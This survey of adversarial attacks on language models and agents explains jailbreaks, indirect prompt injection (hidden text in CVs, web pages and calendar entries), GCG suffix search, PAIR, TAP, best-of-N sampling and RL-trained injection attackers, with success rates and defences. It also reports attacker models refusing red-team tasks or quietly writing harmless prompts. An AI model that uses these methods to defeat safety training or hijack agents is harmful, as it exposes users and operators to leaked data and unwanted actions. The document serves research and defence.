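# Adversarial attacks on language model agents: universal suffixes, transfer between models and the limits of robustness

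## What an adversarial attack on a language model is

An adversarial attack on a machine learning model is an input chosen, by calculation or by trial and error, to make the model produce an output that its developer or user did not want. The earliest targets were spam filters and image classifiers. Research has since moved to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser or a code editor and read what those tools return. A successful attack makes a chatbot give a forbidden answer, but it can make an agent leak a file or make a bank transfer.

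### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. For models like Meta's Llama the list has about 32,000 entries, according to Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every entry on the list as the next token. The software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

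P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Anyone who has the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can compute the exact probabilities of a refusal and an agreeing answer to a given request.

Developers shape these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of internet text. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) explain in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that the pretrained model writes fluently but does not reliably follow instructions, because such text contains few instructions paired with answers, and that it reproduces the abuse and bias in its sources. Next, in instruction tuning, the developer trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict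 which answer people prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. If people preferred a polite refusal over a recipe for poison, refusals become likely after such requests. A model trained this way is called an aligned model.

A refusal of this kind is a likely continuation of the text, not a rule enforced by a separate part of the program. The training also may not remove what the model could do before. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that attackers can try to recover harmful capabilities that the tuning had curbed. Carlini's group found that once a reply has begun harmfully, the model continues in the same vein with no further help from the attacker. This makes sense because the model conditions each token on the ones before it, and it means an attacker may need to change only the first words of the reply.

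### From image classifiers to text

Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. NIST dates the first known cases to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown how to get messages past simple spam filters. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues found an effective general method. They used the model's gradient, the rate at which its output changes as each input number changes, to adjust the input towards a wrong answer. Szegedy's group, who worked on deep networks for images, coined the term "adversarial examples".

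*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation a year later. Its best-known picture, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), shows a panda that a network classifies as a gibbon after a change no person can see. A linear classifier shows how this can happen. It multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, so its score for an image x is w·x. Adding a change η to the image makes the score w·x + w·η. If the attacker may move each of the n input numbers by at most ε, the score rises most when every number moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Then η = ε sign(w), and the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights.

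Each number changes by at most ε, but the total effect on the score grows with n. For an image of 150,000 numbers and an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score changes by about 1,050 times the average weight. Random noise of the same size changes the score very little because its effects mostly cancel out.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough. In place of the weights they used the gradient of J, the measure of error that training minimises:

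η = ε sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the model's weights and y is the correct label. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. A type of network that misclassified under 1% of ordinary handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of digits altered in this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The test used ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read.

The limit ε also lets us define robustness precisely. A classifier is robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that no pixel value differs by more than ε. Changes this small don't alter what the picture shows, so any different label is an error.

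Neither the gradient step nor the limit carries over neatly to text, because a token can't be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. It can only be replaced with another token. Trying every combination is also infeasible, since 20 tokens from a list of 32,000 make about 10⁹⁰ different strings. For a while, this seemed to protect language models. Carlini and colleagues tested two existing text attacks, each of which could change up to 30 tokens, on Vicuna, a chat model whose developers had tuned it to avoid toxic output. Each attack made Vicuna produce the chosen toxic words in at most about 8% of trials, whereas the better of the two succeeded in 84% of trials on GPT-2, an older model without such tuning.

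They did not conclude that Vicuna was robust, because the attacks also missed solutions in test problems that were certain to have one. They easily produced harmful output from models that accept images as well as text, where the attacker again has continuous numbers to adjust. The low figures therefore reflected weak search methods. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published a stronger method, which finds suffixes that make aligned models comply.

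The lack of a limit on how much an attacker can change the text is a harder problem. The size of an edit is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, since inserting "not" reverses an instruction while translating a whole page preserves its meaning. NIST describes a chatbot that declines a request containing a forbidden word but answers when the user draws the word as a picture with typed characters, although the two prompts mean the same thing. A user who attacks a chatbot also has no reason to keep the change small or hidden, because nobody else has to be fooled, so the attack can use any possible string.

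It is also less clear what counts as a successful attack, because a reply, unlike a picture of a panda, has no correct label. Carlini's group counted a reply as toxic if it contained a chosen word anywhere. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that any such measure is difficult because a model has a distribution of possible replies to each prompt and developers disagree about what a model should refuse. Some benchmarks, for example, treat respect for copyright as a security property. *Position* (2025), which denies that the field is making any progress, describes attacks on language models as less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the image problem, which itself remains largely unsolved. Its complaint about definitions may hold even if the field is making progress, and a success rate means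 little unless the paper reporting it defines success.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user writes hostile text to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is meant to override instructions that someone else gave the model. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and is modeled on SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

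Developers who build an application on a language model usually give it a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's messages. A direct prompt injection is a user's message that overrides those instructions, for example to make a shop's assistant reveal its confidential pricing rules. An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party, who hides instructions in data that the model later reads on the user's behalf.

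| | Who attacks | Who is usually harmed | Where the text enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The public, if the answer is dangerous | The user's own message |
| Direct prompt injection | The user of an application | The application's operator | The user's message, after the system prompt |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party | The user | A web page, email, file or other data that the model reads |

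*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) gave the first account of the indirect form. The attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or trick a user into pasting it. In one test, instructions hidden from the person viewing a web page influenced Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant, when it read the page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more everyday example in which a recruiter asks a model to score CVs and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it.

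The candidate's request is not dangerous in itself, and a recruiter could make the same one. The problem is that it comes from the candidate. Training a model to refuse requests for weapons would not teach it to refuse this request. An indirect injection can therefore succeed without breaking any rule about content, although some attackers also include a jailbreak.

Usage of the term "jailbreaking" varies. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Simon Willison objected in January 2024 that an earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy had classified jailbreaking as prompt injection, and two months later Willison (2024) devoted a separate post to the difference. NIST's 2025 edition treats jailbreaks as one kind of "direct prompting attacks", a wider class that covers all attacks by the model's main user.

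### The agent loop

An agent works in a cycle. The surrounding software gives the model a system message that lists the available tools, followed by the user's task. The model writes reasoning about what to do next, then a tool call that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The software runs the tool and adds the returned data to the text. The model continues from there, and the steps repeat until the task is complete or the software stops the run. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) calls these steps thought, action and observation.

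In one of their test cases, a user asks who else is invited to a networking event. The model looks in the calendar, and the entry it gets back includes text written by an outsider. If that text contains an instruction to send an email, the model reads it a few lines below the user's question and has an email tool it can use to comply. In the test, a small open model called Qwen3-4B sent the email.

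Trusted and untrusted text mix because a model takes in a single sequence of tokens. Software builds this sequence with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark each stretch as system, user or tool text. Chat users normally cannot alter these markers. But the model processes all the text between them through the same network, and nothing in its architecture prevents a tool's output from acting as an instruction. Developers can train a model to give the user's words priority over tool output, but the model may not learn this well.

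There is some evidence that models learn badly who is speaking. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines how models represent the speaker internally. In ordinary conversations, text marked as the user's also sounds like a user, which makes the effects of marker and style hard to separate. The paper separates them by placing identical passages of web text inside each of five role markers, so that a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) can learn only the effect of the marker. Using these probes, it finds that style and markers feed into the same internal features and that style overrides the markers when the two conflict, so text that sounds like a user can pass for the user's.

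Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, which has a complete cure. With a parameterised query, a programmer sends a command and its data to the database separately, and the database never runs the data as a command. David C warns against expecting an equivalent for language models, because inside the model there is no "data" or "instruction", only the next token. On that view, prompt injection may never be completely cured.

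### What the attacker can see

With white-box access, an attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. This is normally the case for open-weight models, which anyone can download. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what the model returns, as with a commercial model behind an online service. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access by what information the attacker gets back.

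Some services return probabilities along with the text, so an attacker can see when a reworded prompt makes a refusal slightly less likely, even if the model still refuses, and can build on that change. If a service returns only text, a prompt that almost works may get the same refusal as one that is far from working. The attacker then needs another way to judge progress, such as a second language model that grades the replies. NIST also describes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker knows, for example, the model's architecture but not its weights.

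Apart from their access to the model, attackers differ in how much they know about the situation. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact task and the contents of the mailbox from one who knows only that the target is some kind of email assistant. In both cases they assume the attacker knows how the agent works, including its prompt templates. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a defence should hold even when its design is public.

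### How researchers describe results

An attack is universal if one string or pattern works on many different requests or tasks. An example would be a paragraph in a shared document that diverts an office agent whether the user has asked for a summary, a translation or a reply. To make one, an attacker collects k sample cases and looks for the single text a that does best across all of them:

maximise over a: P(y₁* | C(x₁, a)) + … + P(yₖ* | C(xₖ, a))

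Here xᵢ is the fixed part of case i (system prompt, user's request, tool descriptions), C inserts the attacker's text where untrusted data would appear, and yᵢ* is the reply the attacker wants. When k = 1, this is an attack on a single task. A universal text does not have to contain the details of each case, because the agent's context already supplies the tool names and the call format.

An attack transfers when it is made on one model, the source model, and succeeds on another, the target model. For instance, a researcher might find a suffix on a downloaded model and see it work unchanged on a commercial chatbot. Universality does not guarantee transfer. The universal injections that Hofer and colleagues made worked on new tasks, but those made on small open models failed on OpenAI's GPT-5.

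The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attack achieves its goal. If a tester attacks each of 100 scenarios ten times and succeeds exactly once in each, the rate is 10% when counted by attempt and 100% when counted by scenario. The goal also varies between studies. Carlini's group searched replies for a word, while AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, checks the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred.

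Attacks can also be static or adaptive. A static attack comes from a fixed list, as when a tester replays last year's published jailbreaks against a new filter. In an adaptive attack, the attacker studies how the defence works and revises each blocked attempt. A defence can do very well against static attacks and still fail against adaptive ones, as Nasr and colleagues found with most of the 12 defences they attacked.

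## Searching for a suffix with the model's gradients

An attacker who has a model's weights can treat the choice of hostile text as an optimisation problem. The attacker defines a number that falls as the model comes closer to complying, then changes the text to lower it. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the user's request unchanged and searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes an aligned model answer the request instead of refusing when added after it.

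### The objective

GCG targets the first few words of the model's reply, an opening that agrees and repeats what the user asked for. The attacker can leave the rest to the model, since a reply that begins by complying tends to continue that way. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because a request has many possible answers, and the one the attacker writes down may be unlikely even from a model that is willing to help. It would also fit only that request.

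Repeating the request matters because a model can agree without going on to answer. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke would also make the model begin with a yes, but the model would then tell a joke instead of answering the question.

If x is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and y* is the agreeing opening, the number to be lowered is the negative log-likelihood of that opening:

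L(x) = −log P(y* | x)

The probability of the opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the loss is a sum with one term for each token. Take an opening of two tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and, once the first is in place, gives the second 0.5. The opening then has a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, and with natural logarithms the loss is

L = −log 0.01 − log 0.5 = 4.61 + 0.69 = 5.30

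Suppose one change to the suffix would make the second token certain, lowering the loss to 4.61, and another would raise the first token's probability to 0.1, lowering the loss to 3.00. The search picks the change with the lower loss, which is the one that makes the first token more likely. Most of the loss comes from that token, where the model would otherwise start to refuse.

A low loss is only a proxy for success. The model can write the agreeing words and then refuse, or give a useless answer, so a tester still has to generate the full reply and judge it.

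### The search

There are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, so the search has to go in small steps. Even changing a single token of the current suffix gives about 640,000 options (20 positions times 32,000 replacements), and finding the best by trial would mean running the model on each one.

GCG uses the gradient to narrow this down. Inside the model, each token becomes a list of numbers, and the loss varies smoothly with those. We can write a token as a vector of 32,000 entries, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. The model's first layer multiplies this vector by a matrix, so the software can calculate how the loss would respond if any entry rose slightly. Call that rate gⱼ for entry j. Replacing token a with token b moves one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which suggests that

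change in loss ≈ g_b − g_a

One backward pass through the network computes these rates for every vocabulary entry at every position, which gives a rough estimate of the effect of each of the 640,000 possible replacements.

The estimate is rough because a gradient describes very small changes, such as mixing a thousandth of token b into token a. A real replacement swaps the whole token, and the loss may curve sharply in between. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist of promising replacements for each position. It picks 512 of them at random, runs the model on each resulting prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. Then it repeats the process from the new suffix. The method is "greedy" because it takes the best candidate at each step without looking further ahead, and "coordinate" because it changes one position at a time.

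Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, measured how well the gradient predicts which token replacements will help. They were using GCG for a different purpose, to find text that strongly activates chosen features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among the replacements ranked highly by the gradient, those near the top were hardly more likely to help than those further down, although the largest gains did cluster near the top. When they drew candidates from the model's own predictions instead, many of the useful ones were tokens that the gradient had ranked badly. The proportions may differ for jailbreaks, where the goal is to get the model to comply, but the gradient calculation is the same, and Zou and colleagues also describe their gradients as highly noisy.

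The published runs took 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations of the model. That is a tiny fraction of the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, but a lot for an adversarial attack. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) counted 513,000 evaluations for a suffix optimised on two models. They estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, which can need only one to five gradient calculations.

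### One suffix for many requests

So far the search has produced a suffix for one request on one model. To get a universal suffix, the attacker adds up the losses. With requests x₁, x₂ and so on, an agreeing opening yᵢ* for each, and several models m, the search looks for the single suffix s that minimises

L(s) = sum over all i and m of −log P_m(yᵢ* | xᵢ, s)

Each step works as before, except that the search takes its shortlist from the combined gradients and must run every candidate on all the requests and models.

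Because the loss is logarithmic, failing badly on even one request raises a suffix's total loss sharply. Suppose one suffix gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.25 on one request and 0.005 on another, while a second suffix gives 0.05 on both. The first has the higher average probability, but its total loss is 6.68, against 5.99 for the second. The search therefore favours strings that change how the model begins its reply to forbidden requests in general over strings that exploit the wording of one request.

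More models can be added to the search in the same way. This is simplest when the models share a token list, because their gradients then apply to the same possible replacements. Zou and colleagues used 25 harmful requests and two sizes of Vicuna, and in a further run added two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Some of the suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots that were not used in the search.

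### Earlier attacks on text

None of these parts was new. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) had already searched for short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output regardless of the surrounding text. They averaged the loss over a dataset and chose replacement tokens using a gradient estimate from HotFlip, a 2017 attack on text classifiers.

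One target was a type of model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. On pairs where the second sentence did follow, such models were right about 90% of the time, but adding one well-chosen trigger word to the second sentence cut this to under 1%. The paper traces the effect to the training data, where certain words tended to appear with certain labels, and the models had learned this shortcut. The shortcut makes a universal attack possible because one text can exploit a pattern that the model relies on for every input. Other triggers made GPT-2 write racist text after unrelated inputs, and a trigger made on a small version of GPT-2 also worked on a larger one.

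AutoPrompt, a 2020 method for composing prompts automatically, is the earlier method most similar to GCG. It also tests a shortlist of replacements, but only at one position chosen in advance. GCG compares replacements across all positions with the same number of evaluations. Zou and colleagues call this change seemingly minor, but it had a surprisingly large effect.

In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues attributed the failure of two existing attacks, ARCA and GBDA, to weak search, because both missed solutions that were certain to exist. To build test problems with known solutions, they took text after which GPT-2 almost always writes the same token, such as "Barack", which it follows with "Obama". They then tried huge numbers of short token sequences in front of that text and recorded the rare cases in which GPT-2 wrote something else, such as a closing bracket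 because the added text had opened one. In each test, the attack had to find text that produced one of these unusual tokens, for which the brute-force search had already found a solution.

ARCA solved 11% of these tests and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, they solved only 31% and 10%. Carlini's group conjectured that a better search would make aligned models produce harmful text. Two of its members, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, were also on the team that published GCG.

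### Results on the models under attack

Zou and colleagues tested GCG on AdvBench, a benchmark of 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests that they wrote for the purpose. An attack succeeded if the model output the exact string or made a reasonable attempt to comply with the request, which a person sometimes had to judge. The attacks had full access to the two models, Vicuna-7B and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

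| Attack success rate in 2023 | Vicuna, GCG | Vicuna, AutoPrompt | Llama-2, GCG | Llama-2, AutoPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 strings, a separate search for each | 88% | 25% | 57% | 3% |
| 100 requests, a separate search for each | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, on the 25 requests used to find it | 100% | 96% | 88% | 36% |
| One suffix, on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Two other methods, which adjust continuous numbers and convert the result back into tokens, never got above 11% on any of these tests.

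On harmful requests, AutoPrompt did almost as well as GCG against Vicuna, so those figures probably reflect Vicuna's weak resistance more than the quality of the search. GCG's lead was larger on Llama-2 and on exact strings, where the attacker has to control every word of the output.

On Llama-2, a universal suffix had a success rate of 84%, against 56% for suffixes tailored to single requests, but the two figures measure different things. The 56% is the share of 100 separate searches that succeeded, while the 84% is the success rate of one suffix from one search. If searches vary a lot in how well they go, a single good one can beat the average of a hundred, and a single bad one could have produced a suffix that almost never worked.

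### Unnatural text is easy to notice

GCG puts no constraint on readability, and its suffixes mostly look like gibberish. A defender can measure this with perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. For a prompt of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) × [log P(x₁) + log P(x₂ | x₁) + … + log P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is calculated from the same kind of sum as the attacker's loss, but over the prompt instead of the reply. Jain and colleagues set a threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request and rejected every prompt above it. On five open models, the filter caught essentially every prompt with a GCG suffix.

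The filter also wrongly flagged an average of about 6% of ordinary instructions from a standard test set, and a version that checks the text in short stretches flagged about 9%. Jain's group considered losing roughly one harmless query in ten untenable for a filter that simply blocks prompts, though it might be tolerable if flagged prompts only went on to further checks.

An attacker who knows about the filter can add the prompt's perplexity to the loss and search for a suffix that both passes the filter and gets the model to comply. Attackers usually defeat detectors for image classifiers this way. GCG struggled to do both, and as the weight on natural-looking text rose, its success rate soon fell below that of the request with no suffix. The defence held against the search methods of 2023, but Jain and colleagues left open whether a stronger method would defeat it.

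### Later measurements

Repeat measurements of GCG's success rate have mostly been lower than the 2023 figures, sometimes much lower. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports results on a newer collection of harmful requests, some of which come from AdvBench. On the AdvBench requests, GCG succeeded 83% of the time against Vicuna but only 6% against Llama-2.

Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran the attack on three open models with a reduced budget. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the attack successful on 62.6% of AdvBench requests for the model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% for the one with a billion and 4.0% for the one with 20 billion. They conclude that larger models are harder to attack this way. They may be right, but the three models come from three different companies, so differences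 in safety training could also explain the pattern.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, found even lower success rates. One of them read all 1,040 replies to GCG attacks and counted successes on 4.2% of requests for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. Their search used a fortieth of the evaluations in the original runs, so these results don't contradict the 56% reported in 2023, but they show how much the success rate depends on the size of the attacker's search.

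The measured success rate also depends on how a study scores replies. A common shortcut is to count an attack as successful if the reply lacks a stock refusal phrase such as an apology. By this measure, attacks on the smallest model in the study by Tan and colleagues succeeded 93.3% of the time instead of 62.6%. Wan and colleagues describe a model that answered a request for fake news with an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, which counts as a success because it contains no refusal. When they ran eight automatic scoring methods on identical replies, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the methods disagreed about which Llama model was weaker. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring can make a fair comparison of attacks impossible. Still, a spread of about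 six percentage points can't account for a drop from 56% to 4%, and the smaller search probably explains much more of it.

The low figures don't show that the models are robust, for the reason Carlini's group gave in 2023. Wan and colleagues also attacked both Llama models by editing their internal activations to suppress refusal, which succeeded on 66% to 97% of the same requests, depending on the scoring method. The 4% therefore can't be explained by the models being unable to produce harmful answers, although this doesn't prove that a suffix exists that would elicit them.

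The search gives inconsistent results. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, the median gap between the best and worst result was 20% of the feature's strongest activation on ordinary text. The method randomly selects which candidates to test, and because the search is greedy, a poor early choice can lead to a suffix that no single replacement improves. Nasr and colleagues called gradient-based attacks on language models "still unreliable" in 2025 and generally recommended other kinds.

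Hofer and colleagues adapted GCG to agents in 2026. A search for a single task took about an hour and a half on an NVIDIA H200, a high-end data-centre chip, and a search for a universal injection took about 22 hours. They attribute the modest results to unstable optimisation with any reasonable amount of computation. They then removed the gradient and proposed replacements at random, keeping everything else the same. On a small open model and two of their four groups of tasks, the random version succeeded in about 33% of attempts and the original in about 25%.

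The difference is small and the test was narrow, so the result doesn't show that gradients are useless. But the gains in that test seem to have come from trying candidates and keeping the best, which requires no gradient. An attacker who doesn't need the gradient may not need the weights either, as long as they have another way to tell whether a change has helped.

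## Attacks that need only the model's answers

An attacker without the model's weights can still search by trial and error. In a black-box attack, the attacker sends a prompt to the target model, scores the response, and uses the score to revise the prompt. The attacker lacks the gradient that GCG uses to propose prompts, so the proposals have to come from random choice, a second language model or a person.

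| Family | What the attacker must see | Feedback | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement by a second model | Text of the replies | The reply and a judge's score | Tens per request |
| Random search | Probabilities of output tokens | Whether an agreeing first word became more likely | Up to 10,000 per run |
| Repeated sampling | Text of the replies | Success or failure | 100 to 10,000 per request |
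| Attackers trained by reinforcement learning | Replies or an agent's actions | A reward that changes the attacker's weights | Many in training, few afterwards |
| Human testers | What any user or outsider sees | Their own reading of the replies | Few, but slow |

### Refinement by a second model

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another. The attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge (usually a third model) decides whether the reply is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker model receives the prompt, the reply and the score, assesses what to improve, and tries again. The target receives each prompt without the earlier ones.

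PAIR's prompts are readable, so a perplexity filter is much less effective against them than against GCG's suffixes. When Chao's group passed finished attacks through such a filter, PAIR still succeeded on 81% of requests to Vicuna, down from 88%.

In 2023, with at most 90 queries per request, far fewer than GCG uses, PAIR succeeded on 88% of 100 requests for Vicuna, 48% for GPT-4, 4% for Llama-2 and none for Claude 2.1. These rates are now out of date. Most successes came on the first or second try, and in very long runs the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. Some of PAIR's success therefore probably came from making many fresh starts, and less from learning from refusals.

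*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) extended PAIR into a tree search called TAP. At each step, the attacker model writes several variants of its prompt, an evaluator model discards those that have drifted from the original request, and the highest-scoring of the rest go on to the next round. Against GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% of 50 requests with an average of 22.5 queries, compared with 44% and 47.1 queries for PAIR. Removing the branching lowered TAP's success rate to 48%. Removing the check for drift lowered it to 72% and more than doubled the number of queries. The query counts exclude calls to the attacker and evaluator models, which also cost money. Against Llama-2, which has strong safety training, TAP did no better than PAIR, succeeding on 4% of requests.

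Both methods depend on the judge. A false positive ends the search with a prompt that doesn't work, and a missed success prolongs it unnecessarily. Mehrotra's group measured a false positive rate of 13% for their judge. Chao's group chose one with fewer false positives, but it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human annotators recognised, so their published success rates may be too low.

The attacker model may also refuse, since safety training discourages writing jailbreaks. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. GPT-3.5 was the weakest of the three attackers that Chao's group compared, and they suspected its safety training was part of the reason. *ATTCK-R* (October 2026) found that most of the instruction-tuned models it tried as attackers refused. Some refused openly, which stopped the software because it could not read the reply. Others kept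 to the required format but wrote harmless prompts, producing long exchanges with no real attacks. A tester who looked only at the success rate could wrongly conclude that the target is robust.

A language model used to attack other models may refuse the task. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), earlier studies mostly avoided this problem by using attackers with little safety training. Not all models refuse, though. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke other models over several turns of conversation.

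### Random search on output probabilities

Random search is the most similar of these attacks to GCG. It changes part of a suffix at random and keeps the change if the target model becomes more likely to begin its reply with an agreeing word. It needs the probability of that word but no gradient. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) classes this as grey-box access.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) reported success on all 50 test requests for a long list of models, including Llama-2 and GPT-4o, with GPT-4 judging the replies. These figures are now out of date, and they don't measure random search alone, because the attacks started from prompts that the researchers had written by hand and adapted to particular models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the handwritten prompt reached 100% without any search. On the smallest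 Llama-2, the prompt alone had a success rate of 0%. Random search raised it to 50%, and further adaptation raised it to 100%.

The method fails when the service hides the probabilities, as Anthropic's did, so Andriushchenko and colleagues had to attack the Claude models in other ways. Noise in the probabilities also weakens it. When the researchers sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, with every setting fixed to make the output repeatable, the probabilities still varied. The search may therefore keep a change that did nothing, because random variation made it look like a small gain.

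### Repeated sampling

An attacker can also try many random variations of a request instead of revising it deliberately. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) used software to make small random changes to how a request was written, keeping its meaning recognisable. The software sent new versions until one drew a harmful reply or it reached the limit of N attempts. They tested 159 requests and checked the apparent successes by hand. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form, to 41% within 100 varied attempts, and to 78% within 10,000. For GPT-4o, the rate at 10,000 was 89%. These rates are also from 2024, but the way they increase with the number of attempts is still relevant.

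If each attempt at a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a request with p = 1% has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. For a request with p = 0.01%, the chance is 1% after 100 attempts and 63% after 10,000. A test set made of these two requests would have an expected success rate of 32% at N = 100 attempts per request and 82% at N = 10,000. The average rises slowly over a very wide range of N because attacks on the easy requests succeed first and the remaining requests need far more attempts.

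Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate S roughly followed a power law,

−log S(N) = a N^(−b)

with a and b fitted separately for each model. From the first 1,000 samples of each text attack, they could predict the rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. The formula approaches 100% as N grows, and they suggested that the method might eventually jailbreak any request. That would be true only if every request has some chance of success, however small, and a curve fitted to the requests that fell can't establish this for the others. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also disputes the formula, finding that success rates don't follow a clean power law. Forecasts far beyond the measured range are therefore doubtful.

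Repeated attempts help an attacker only if something varies between them, and *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this variation has to come from randomness in the prompt or in the target and its defences. If the prompt never changes and the model always answers it the same way, repeating the attempt gains nothing. Hughes's group found that 500 varied prompts succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as sending the plain request 500 times, depending on the model. But when they sent a successful prompt again, it worked only about 20% of the time, so many of the successes were due to chance, on prompts the model would usually refuse.

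A run of 100 samples on GPT-4o cost only $9 and reached a success rate of 50%. But the method does not learn from failed attempts, so a request with a tiny chance of success per attempt takes a huge number of queries. A provider that monitors its users is likely to notice thousands of versions of one forbidden request.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adjusts the attacker model's weights so that prompts like the rewarded ones become more likely, which lets the model learn permanently from failed attempts. *Learning to Inject* (2026) applies this to prompt injection. The attacker only needs to query the agent and see whether it carried out the injected action. The paper also rewards attacks that leave the user's own task completed, but an outsider would normally have the extra knowledge this requires only when practising on their own copy of the agent.

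A common training scheme has the attacker write a group of K prompts for the same case and reinforces those that did better than the group's average. If all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. When each prompt succeeds with probability s, the chance that a group contains both a success and a failure is

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With K = 10, this is about 40% when s is 5%, but only 0.1% when s is 0.01%. Against a very robust model, an untrained attacker almost never gets a first success to learn from.

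Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Climbing the Hill* with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. Two existing reinforcement learning methods had a 0% success rate against both models on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases against agents. The researchers then trained a small open model against a series of increasingly robust targets, each of which it could already beat occasionally. Given ten attempts per case, the resulting attacker succeeded in 93.8% of cases against Luna and 45.0% against Terra. Its individual attempts succeeded 69.6% of the time against Luna and 18.3% against Terra. The earlier methods had scored 0% because their attackers never started learning, so those scores were very weak evidence of the two models' robustness.

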